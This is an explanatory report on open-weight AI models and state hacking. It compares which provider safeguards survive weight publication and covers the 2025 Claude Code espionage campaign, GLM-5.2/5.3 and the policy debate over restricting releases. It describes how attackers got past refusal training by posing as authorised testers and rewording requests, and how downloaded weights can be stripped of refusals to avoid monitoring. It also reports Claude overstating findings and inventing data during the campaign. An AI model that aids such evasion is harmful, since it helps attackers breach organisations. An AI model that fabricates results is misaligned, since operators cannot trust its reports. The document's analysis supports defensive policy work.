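# Open-weight AI models and state hacking: avoiding provider safeguards, and the hardware and electricity it takes

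## Open-weight models, provider safeguards and how states hack with AI

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model doesn't publish the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service or an approved host. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse hackers' requests, monitor its customers and ban them, but someone who downloads a model and runs it privately doesn't go through such a company.

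State-affiliated groups, meaning hackers whom investigators link to a government as employees, contractors or proxies, already use AI in their operations. How much open-weight models help these groups avoid the safeguards on closed models is disputed, as is whether to restrict the release of open-weight models. The answers depend partly on chips and electricity, because some of these states may not have enough of either to run many copies of a large model at once.

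### Models, tokens and agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. To produce each token, a computer runs the preceding text through the model's weights, which requires specialised chips if the model is large. Anyone with the weights and the chips could run the model offline, without contacting the developer.

People often call open-weight models "open source". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prefer "open-weight" because most developers publish the weights without the training code or data. They place models on a scale of access, from those that outsiders cannot use, through those that customers reach over the internet, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, to those whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The download matters most to a hacker, because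 the weights are enough to run the model and retrain it.

A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent keeps working through a series of steps. The model proposes an action, such as running a command, then software carries it out and returns the result so the model can choose the next step. This software, called a harness, also supplies the tools, instructions and a memory of earlier steps. Anyone with some programming skill can write a harness for a closed or open model. In a multi-agent system, several agents work at once, usually with one assigning tasks to the others.

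Agents use up tokens quickly. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had models attack a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack skills. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, or about 75 million words.

### What a provider can do about misuse

Provider safeguards are the measures that the company running a model takes to stop misuse. What a safeguard needs in order to work determines whether it still works after a developer publishes the weights.

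- Refusal training happens before release. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, and the habit sits in the weights. It needs no server, account or log, so it travels with every downloaded copy, although AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily.
- Classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and block the dangerous ones. They run alongside the model and so need control of the server. Anthropic trains the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to sort cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and accepts that they will block some harmless ones. At Fable 5's launch they were meant to stop even penetration testing, in which professionals attack a client's systems with permission, because the company had no good way yet to limit such work to people it could trust.
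- Monitoring means searching past requests for patterns that a single request would not reveal. It needs a log, and a way to connect the entries to a customer. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which loosens the safeguards for approved security professionals, generally obliges members to let the company retain their data for this purpose.
- Identity checks need an account and a customer willing to prove who they are. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's programme show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie; organisations also supply a business registration number. OpenAI checks government IDs too, and since 1 September 2026 it has required individual members of its trusted-access scheme to log in with a passkey held on a physical device, as Biometric Update reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.
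- Tiered access builds on those checks. OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on its GPT-6.2 models for most customers, and reduces refusals only for those with approval for the higher tier of Daybreak, its security programme. Anthropic reviews applications for its own top tier together with the US government. In OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the company writes that it does not expect such checks to prevent all misuse.
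- Regional blocks depend on knowing where a customer is and who owns it. OpenAI does not offer its products in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). With Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the company barred any business more than half owned by firms from places it does not serve, wherever that business operates. It admitted that companies from those places had kept getting in through foreign subsidiaries. The Decoder named Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China as countries under the rule.
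- Bans need an account to close. They work best alongside identity checks, since otherwise the same person can open another account.
- Withdrawal and repair need control of every copy. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a case from June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

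Once a model's weights are public, refusal training is the only safeguard that still applies to every copy, and users can remove it. Publication is also permanent. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a motivated person can still find a saved copy. Theft of a closed model's weights would have the same effects, but the researchers found no publicly documented case as of December 2025.

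### Three ways to run an open-weight model

People can use an open-weight model without downloading it. Many developers that publish a model's weights also run the model on their own servers and sell access by the token. A hacker who buys that access has an account with the developer and sends it every request, so the developer can filter requests, log them and ban the account, just as Anthropic can, though it may not want to. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. If so, a Chinese developer's service might be no obstacle to a Chinese state group, while a group from another country would leave a record in China of its work.

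Other companies can take the published weights and run the model for their own customers. These hosts control the server and the accounts, and they decide what to block. They can also add their own filters. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a filter for child sexual abuse imagery that Google runs separately from Anthropic's. But Claude is a closed model, so Anthropic can set terms for its hosts. For example, security professionals who use Claude through Google's agent platform must turn on data sharing with Anthropic before they get looser safeguards. A developer that has published its weights has little such control over hosts, and a hacker banned by one host can look for another with the same model.

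Self-hosting means running the model on hardware the user controls, so no provider can see the requests or cut off access to the model. A group that rents a whole server has only part of this protection, because the server's owner has an account for the group and can switch the machine off, even if it never handles the requests.

| | Developer's own service | Another company's service | Self-hosting |
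|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Present | Present unless the host removes it | Present until the user removes it |
| Classifiers | If the developer adds them | If the host adds them | None, unless the user wants them |
| Log of requests | The developer can keep one | The host can keep one | Only the user's own |
| Identity checks, regional blocks, bans | Possible | Possible | None |
| Withdrawal | The developer can end its service | The host can end its service | Nobody can recall the copy |

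Claims that open-weight models put hackers beyond anyone's reach are therefore true of self-hosting and doubtful for hosted use.

### The campaign of September 2025

The best-documented state hacking operation involving AI used a closed model. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Two months later, the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, was using the tool to break into other organisations. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues hacking campaigns, slightly more cautiously describes the group as a "likely China nexus" actor. The hackers accessed Claude Code as users. Logan Graham of Anthropic told a US House hearing that nobody had hacked the company or compromised the model's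 internal code, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

People chose the targets, and a coordinating program built around Claude Code split each attack into small technical jobs for separate Claude agents. One agent might scan a network while another tested stolen passwords or sorted through a database. The program tracked each attack's progress, moved it from one phase to the next and gathered the results, so an operation could run for several days without an operator having to piece together what had happened. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source ones that security testers use. Woodward and Rogoyski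 report that independent analysts thought the new elements were the coordination and the volume.

The agents stopped for human approval at a few points, such as before moving from reconnaissance to a live attack, before using stolen logins to go deeper into a network, and before taking data out. In a short public summary, Anthropic estimated that a campaign needed perhaps four to six human decisions. In one example from the full report, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, the agents spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take.

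Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, so the figure measures activity, and the small human share includes choosing the victims and deciding to attack. Outside researchers doubted the claim of 90 percent autonomy and were more measured about the importance of the case, according to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Anthropic's summary originally stated that the AI made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is still far faster than people can work.

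Claude made mistakes that slowed the group down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported logins that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check every result, and Anthropic regards this unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The operators got past Claude's refusal training by posing as employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests and giving the agents tasks that looked innocent out of context. This worked long enough to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards, it improved its classifiers and began building systems to catch autonomous attacks earlier.

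The safeguards had mixed results. Refusal training failed, and the regional block did not keep the group out, although Anthropic had tightened it only days before it detected the campaign. The company did not explain how the hackers got their accounts. Monitoring detected the campaign, but late. There is evidence that the group passed its access to some victims' networks to other teams once the first intrusions had met their goals, and closing a Claude account does not remove a back door from a victim's network. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that the same operating model had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

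Anthropic could report the operation because the group sent its work through Anthropic's servers, though the company acknowledged that it sees only the use of Claude. The group's coordinating program could have sent its tasks to a different model. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider would have had an account to ban or logs to search, and the victims would have had to find the intruders without a provider's warning.

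An open-weight model would have had to be good enough, and in July 2026 AISI still put the leading ones four to seven months behind closed models at hacking. A weaker model might have made more of the mistakes that the operators were already spending time on. The group would also have needed servers and the electricity to run them. It is unclear whether avoiding Anthropic's monitoring would have made up for losing Claude.

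## The case that open weights let states avoid provider safeguards

People who think open weights defeat provider safeguards say that state hackers no longer have to choose between a capable model and one they can run privately. Several made this case in June 2026, when the US government restricted access to Anthropic's strongest models and the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which many users found nearly as good as leading American models.

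The American dispute centred on Mythos 5. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen explain that it is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and that Anthropic supplies it only to vetted organisations. The licensing order took both models offline, but on 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it could restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted US organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Officials had assumed that locking down Mythos would slow adversaries' access to similar abilities, but SecureWorld thought GLM-5.2 had already cast doubt on this.

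Different people defend different parts of the argument. In full, it goes:

1. Developers have published the weights of models that are good enough for state hacking.
2. Whoever holds the weights can remove the refusal training, the only safeguard that comes with them.
3. Nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.
4. When a group runs a model on its own hardware, no provider can log its requests or close its account.
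5. States have the skill and money to run models this way.
6. Therefore, the safeguards on closed models restrain only the hackers who choose to use closed models.

If this is right, Anthropic can still catch a state group that uses Claude, as it did in September 2025, but the group chose to take that risk and can continue hacking with an open-weight model after a ban.

### How good the model has to be

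Tom Uren, who writes the security newsletter Seriously Risky Business, argued in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that freely available models had become extremely useful for coordinating hacking tasks. He was responding to a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies' leaders said that AI models were only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Uren took the agencies to believe that nobody could now limit these abilities to well-meaning users, and he agreed.

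He did not claim that open-weight models had caught up completely. He cited an independent evaluation that found Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, competitive with recent closed models on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. He also accepted that hackers couldn't just ask an open-weight model to run a whole campaign. He thought the models mainly made expert users faster.

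If a job needs only a certain level of ability, a hacker can do it with any model above that level, however much better the best closed model is. Uren's argument can therefore hold despite the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured, as long as open-weight models are above that level. Uren thinks they are, at least for what he calls "straightforward, workaday hacking".

Uren's main example is a man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS obtained the man's working files and found that he often gave only vague instructions, leaving the model to find weaknesses, write the attack code and collect the data. Uren believes the hacker could now get the same automation from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, on his own hardware. The hacker didn't use Qwen, so this is Uren's judgement, and breaking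 into 14 companies may be easier than the work an intelligence service wants done.

Uren has no obvious commercial stake in the conclusion. His sponsor that week, the security firm Trail of Bits, had just announced a partnership with OpenAI, which would gain little if people believed restrictions on closed models were pointless.

Others rated GLM-5.2 more highly. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that it rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the running cost. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that it matched leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was more restrained and compared the model's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months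 older.

### Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. The company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities, through practice in controlled environments. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. It also planned to limit the most sensitive security functions to verified users.

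While promoting the release as a benefit to defenders, Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. The admission is somewhat more credible because Z.ai had little to gain by making it.

Anthropic responded after the release with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explained why the company had limited access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos. That model could build sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability, so it gave defenders a head start, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models had arrived, including GLM-5.3.

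They complained that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards". In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious actors, though they accepted that defenders could benefit from the model too.

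Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it benefits commercially from a comparison in which Claude resists every attack. OpenAI has the same interest. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, its president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Their warnings may still be right, but both companies would gain customers if governments or businesses became wary of open-weight models.

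Anthropic's warning also supports only part of the argument. Anthropic criticises Z.ai for lax safeguards, which implies that stronger ones would have helped. People who hold the full argument doubt this, at least for states, because a group with the weights and enough skill could remove even strong refusal training. Anthropic also defends its restrictions on Mythos as a way to gain time, and they could have gained time even if every state group now has a comparable model.

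### Running a model without a provider

Travis Lanham, founder and chief technology officer of the security company Armadin, told Axios in June that an attacker running GLM-5.2 on their own hardware could remove the guardrails, retrain the model for particular targets and work "with zero visibility to any provider or defender". Self-hosting does hide the attacker's conversation with the model from the provider, but Lanham overstates the effect on defenders, who may still notice the attack when it reaches the victim's network.

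Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could use prompts to get past GLM-5.2's refusals. Some had gotten the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. Roye Bass of the anti-ransomware company Halcyon said criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots or stolen access to commercial models could now make their own substitutes from GLM-5.2.

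All three work for companies that sell protection from hackers, so they benefit when customers take the threat seriously. Their evidence also mostly concerns criminals. It applies to states if a state group can do at least what a forum member can. That seems a safe assumption for well-funded intelligence services, but less safe for small groups of contractors or proxies. Baker said that much of the AI-written malware seen so far wasn't very good, and that few hackers yet knew how to use AI to expand their operations massively.

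Uren calls the guardrails on open-weight models ineffective and easy to remove, but he also has a low opinion of those on closed models. The hacker in Addis Ababa told the models he was running an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren concludes that a model can't distinguish legitimate security work from crime without information about the user's intent.

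If closed models refuse so little, hackers who switch to open-weight models to avoid refusals gain little and give up a better model. The main attraction of open weights must then be that they let hackers avoid monitoring and bans.

### What a monitored service reveals

Joshua Saxe, who writes a blog on security and AI, makes this argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, published shortly after GLM-5.2's release. He bases it on operational security, the practice of keeping an operation's details from the other side. He says hackers using closed models had to keep opening fake accounts as providers closed the old ones, and had to word their requests so that the model would help. Even when they managed both, the provider kept a log. If it discovered the hackers months later, it could read back through their methods, goals and targets.

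Saxe compares this to "hiding in a panopticon", a prison in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time. He thinks the risk of exposure was enough to limit hackers' use of AI agents over the previous nine months. He believes GLM-5.2 removed that risk because it was the first open-weight model that people widely accepted as able to work through long tasks the way Claude Code does.

States have particular reasons to care about exposure. A list of targets shows what a government wants to know, and a hacking method loses much of its value once defenders can recognise it. The company that holds the log may also be in the country the hackers are spying on, and may pass the log to that country's government.

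A Russian espionage case shows how much a provider can learn about hackers who use its model. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a group it calls GTG-20006, whose activity matched public reporting on the Russian hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The company published the online handle of a Russian-speaking operator and the names of the group's malware. It identified more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked or planned to attack, including ministries, embassies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It could also tell what the group wanted, because the hackers had spent several days using Claude to reverse-engineer stolen software from a drone's vision system.

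Anthropic also learned how the group avoided detection. AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until the products no longer did. The company says it disrupted the activity and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

Without these records, investigators would have had to rely on traces left elsewhere, such as on victims' machines or the group's servers. They can still learn a lot from those traces. Microsoft had already reported in July on one of the group's techniques, which involved tampering with hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices.

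Leeron Walter applied the same reasoning to Iran in March 2026, before GLM-5.2 existed. Walter is vice president of strategy at Teramind, which sells data protection software. She said in an interview for *Iran has the intent—and increasingly the tools—for AI-powered cyberattacks* (Goldman, 2026) that a sanctioned state without easy access to American models would be more secure with a local open-weight model than with a monitored commercial one. She predicted that Iran would turn to models with "no kill switch, no logging, and no terms of service".

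Open weights also have no kill switch, which is an advantage separate from secrecy. A provider that bans a group mid-operation can leave it without the agents it relied on, even if the provider never learns who the hackers were. Walter was making a forecast, though, and the same article mentions that Iranian hackers had been using Gemini, Google's closed model.

The threshold argument is also easier to defend if a group highly values secrecy and reliability, because it might then accept a slower model that makes more mistakes, as long as the model can finish the job.

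### Skill and money

Saxe thinks the practical barriers are low. He calls it trivial to retrain GLM-5.2 to agree to any request, and says eight H200s (Nvidia data-centre chips) in "a warehouse somewhere" could run it. He expects compressed versions to need less hardware. He doesn't say how many agents eight chips could support at once.

He also expects an underground market in which criminals run open-weight models and sell access to them, much as they now sell malware and stolen passwords. This would help groups without the skill or chips to host a model. But a group that bought access would again be sending its requests to someone else's server. The seller would be unlikely to report its customers, but it could log their requests, and police or a rival intelligence service might seize or steal the log.

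For states, the claim about resources rests largely on their records as hackers. Bob Kolasky of Exiger, a supply-chain company, told Goldman that Iran's Revolutionary Guard was well resourced and sophisticated, and had been attacking American infrastructure for more than ten years. He added that China could give Iran more help with AI if it chose to. But experts told Goldman there was no public evidence that Iran could direct AI agents at the level of the Chinese campaign of 2025. A service good at breaking into networks doesn't necessarily have the engineers or the chips to run a large model.

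Uren and Saxe draw similar policy lessons. Uren wants governments to improve the security of government and private systems to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk. He calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Saxe would give defenders and security companies wide access to the best closed models, even if some attackers also gained access. He finds it perverse to withhold Mythos, which runs on servers that Anthropic's staff monitor for misuse, while anyone can run GLM-5.2 unmonitored.

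### Claims the argument depends on

For the argument to hold, the following must be true:

- Open-weight models are good enough for the operations that states care about, including long ones against well-defended targets. They must also stay good enough as defenders adopt better AI, which probably requires developers to keep publishing stronger models.
- A group can remove a model's refusal training cheaply and without doing much damage to its hacking ability.
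- State groups can find the engineers, chips and electricity to run as many agents as an operation needs. They must also be able to do so without renting from a company that would identify them or cut them off.
- Provider safeguards cost hackers something today. If a banned group can open a new account within hours and doesn't mind what the provider learns, it has little reason to leave a better closed model.
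- State groups value secrecy and uninterrupted access enough to accept whatever they lose in ability, speed and convenience by hosting a model themselves.

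## The case that provider safeguards still slow states down

Some people accept that nobody can recall a published model but still think the safeguards on closed models are worthwhile. They argue that a safeguard is useful if it makes state hackers wait, spend more or take more risks, even if it can't stop them for good. They give four reasons why safeguards still have this effect: the best hacking models are closed, the best open-weight models are expensive to run, any model needs a good harness and a skilled operator, and a group that uses someone else's server is still exposed to a provider.

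### Preparation time

The capability lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. In its July comparison, AISI called this lag "a preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed models. Defenders can use those models to search software for flaws, and developers can fix the flaws before hackers have a similar model without the safeguards.

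Anthropic had this in mind when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. OpenAI calls the same period a "defender's window" in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Both companies would gain commercially if governments accepted the argument. But Z.ai, which publishes its weights, acted on the same idea by giving security partners early access to GLM-5.3.

Provider safeguards can slow states down only if closed models are better at hacking than open-weight ones, and so far they are. In July, CAISI (2026), part of the US Commerce Department, and AISI tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 and judged it "significantly below" the best closed models. On 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choice on the target, 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Shen (2026)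 thought the results challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese AI.

A model can be well behind the best and still be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone gave it initial access. CAISI called its results preliminary, and they soon went out of date. AISI found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi K3's successor, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new cyber ranges.

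Closed models had improved in the meantime. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range AISI had built. AISI thinks the gap between closed and open-weight models has broadly held, even though today's open-weight models are much better at hacking than those of the summer.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), who criticize current policy in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, also accept that restricting a model gains time, though mostly against particular attacks on particular products. They point out that about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported similar hacking scores for another company's model. But that model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, is also closed, so a provider still controlled it.

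Defenders get a head start only if state hackers can't use the closed model themselves. Restricting access probably keeps them out better than training the model to refuse. In 2025, the Chinese group used prompts to get past Claude's refusal training on a service open to ordinary customers, whereas Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview. AISI's argument is therefore stronger for models restricted to vetted organisations than for those on general sale.

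### A flaw found in month 0

Suppose defenders use a closed model in month 0 to find a flaw in widely used software. The developer publishes a fix in month 1, and organisations install it at different times. In month 5, someone releases an open-weight model that can find the same flaw.

Five months is a realistic estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about five months after Mythos 5, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag slightly higher.

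If hackers had the closed model, they could attack each computer from month 0 until its owner installed the fix, but if they have to wait for the open-weight model, they can't start until month 5. The wait shortens an organisation's exposure by up to five months, and eliminates it if the organisation installs the fix by month 5.

But publishing a fix can reveal the flaw. Hackers can compare the old and new code to see what the developer changed, which is easier than finding the flaw from scratch. A weaker open-weight model might be able to do this in month 1, four months before such models can find the flaw without the fix.

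| When the owner installs the fix | Exposure if hackers have the closed model in month 0 | Exposure if hackers must wait until month 5 | Exposure if the fix reveals the flaw in month 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1 month | None | None |
| Month 3 | 3 months | None | 2 months |
| Month 9 | 9 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Never | From month 0 onwards | From month 5 onwards | From month 1 onwards |

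If the fix doesn't reveal the flaw, the delay completely protects an organisation that installs it in month 3, partly protects one that installs it in month 9, and only postpones the attack on one that never installs it. If the fix does reveal the flaw, the delay gives each of them only one extra month.

A state group may also have found the flaw on its own before month 0. The delay doesn't stop the group from using the flaw, but the fix does on every computer where the owner installs it. Defenders with a good closed model can therefore stop attacks that a state was already relying on.

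An experiment from October shows that hackers could use open-weight models to exploit published fixes. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, makes some fixes public in Firefox's code before it ships them to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how their team at the research group Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 use these fixes to look for flaws. It built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read a file on their computer. The model had up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest attempt took 12.

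Even people who installed every Firefox update immediately would have been vulnerable, because the hackers could start work before the update existed. But attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed, and similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers ship fixes faster and keep them private until then, which would preserve more of the defenders' head start.

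### Slow patching and old thefts

One objection is that a few months' delay helps little when organisations are slow to install fixes. A state also keeps whatever it has already stolen.

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be AI finding vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them. In May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned organisations to prepare for a flood of fixes to old software in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026). The AI researcher Lambert recounts in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that by October there were so many critical disclosures that people were talking about "Black October". He expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. If defenders use their head start to produce more fixes than IT staff can install, many organisations will end up in the lower rows of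 the table.

People who value the delay can reply that it doesn't have to protect everyone. A state usually wants to break into particular organisations, and a ministry that installs fixes quickly is safer even if most companies are slow. This reply is weaker if the ministry depends on a supplier that is slow to install fixes, since the hackers may get in through the supplier.

Defenders also get this head start repeatedly, as long as closed models stay ahead and their owners give defenders early access. By the time an open-weight model catches up with one closed model, defenders have a newer one and can use it to look for flaws that the open-weight model can't find.

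No safeguard can recover stolen documents, but intelligence goes out of date, so a state that wants to know what a ministry is planning next year has to stay in its network or break in again. A provider that catches a group can warn the victims, as Anthropic did in 2025, so they can change their passwords and look for back doors.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, by September, software makers had issued fixes at record rates since the Five Eyes warning in June, and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is what one would expect if the head start were working, but it is weak evidence about states, because spies try not to be noticed. GLM-5.3's weights had also been public for only a few weeks. The article is mainly about a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that attackers can use AI more freely than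 defenders can.

The NCSC has since become more insistent. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it said the progress of the best models had changed the risks for all organisations. It wants IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This suggests that most organisations don't do so yet.

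### Expensive to own, risky to rent

The strongest open-weight models are huge. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and running it privately takes enough specialised chips to hold them. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, considers the model too expensive.

Hosted use is much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long attack on one of its ranges cost $46 with GLM-5.2, about half what it cost with the closed models it compared. In AISI's later tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 per successful run (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). Any intelligence service could afford these prices.

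But a group that pays these prices is using someone else's servers, so it has a provider again unless it pays for its own hardware. The cost argument is therefore stronger when combined with the exposure argument, because a state can use a strong open-weight model cheaply or privately, but it is hard to do both.

The risk a group takes by renting depends on whether the provider monitors its customers' activity. Ament and colleagues told GLM-5.3 that their attacks on Firefox were a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as real attackers would. The attacks triggered no safeguards or refusals from any provider, including Z.ai. A provider that keeps logs could still discover a group later.

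### Harnesses and operators

Hackers need more than a model. Riegler and colleagues tested how much a harness contributes by planting nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and having a very small open-weight model look for them. They gave the model search patterns, prepared inputs to crash the program, and a tool for detecting memory errors. The system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop. Without the patterns and prepared inputs, the model couldn't trigger any of the flaws, although it identified two of the faulty lines.

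The experiment doesn't show that harnesses matter more than models, and Riegler and colleagues don't claim it does. They had improved the harness over five versions against the same nine flaws, and they didn't try a larger model, which might have needed less help. Liu and colleagues, whom they cite, provide better evidence in their research on a system called AgentFlow. With the same model, success on 89 computer tasks ranged from 20 to 80 percent depending on the harness.

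The Firefox experiment also shows how much work happens before an attack. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total, including on early tests and building a realistic environment. A group that downloads GLM-5.3 gets none of that preparation with it.

Skilled operators matter too, especially to spies who want to stay hidden. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March the NCSC found AI models' attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect. AISI compares models on ranges with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well there may still need a skilled person to help it avoid detection in a real network.

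These requirements probably slow inexperienced groups more than intelligence services. Riegler and colleagues don't think a lack of harnesses holds back state-aligned groups, and they note that anyone can use a published harness. The Chinese group of 2025 had already built its own coordinating program. Small contractors and proxies may have more trouble, at least until they can copy someone else's work.

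Skilled hackers can also make the delay matter less. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US military, argues that testing models in isolation understates the danger, because hackers use them with harnesses and tools. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 kept up with a better closed model for the first 11 steps of a 32-step attack and then stalled, but a good operator might have helped it continue.

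A more worrying example is AgentFlow, which used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, two of them critical. The work took seven days on 192 chips. A state with good engineers and that much hardware may not have to wait for an open-weight model that can find such flaws without help.

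## The case that restricting open weights would cost defenders more than it delays states

Opponents of restrictions on open-weight models argue that a capable state's intelligence service can get the same help elsewhere. If a developer keeps a model's weights private, by choice or by government order, a small security team may have no comparable alternative. On this view, restrictions mainly delay criminals and defenders, and the harm from delaying defenders may outweigh the benefit of delaying states.

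### What a state can use instead

An intelligence service can misuse a closed model, as the Chinese group did with Claude in 2025. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviews the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish. It found advanced hacking groups using closed models to write malware, study defences and apply for jobs at companies they wanted to infiltrate. Attackers mostly used the models to work faster and rarely for new kinds of attack. This suggests that a state with enough experienced hackers could do much of the same work without AI, only more slowly.

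Chinese intelligence services might also get a model from a Chinese company even if the company never published the weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models with the House's China committee, devotes an annex to Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. Iran and North Korea have no comparable companies, so this alternative is mostly available to China.

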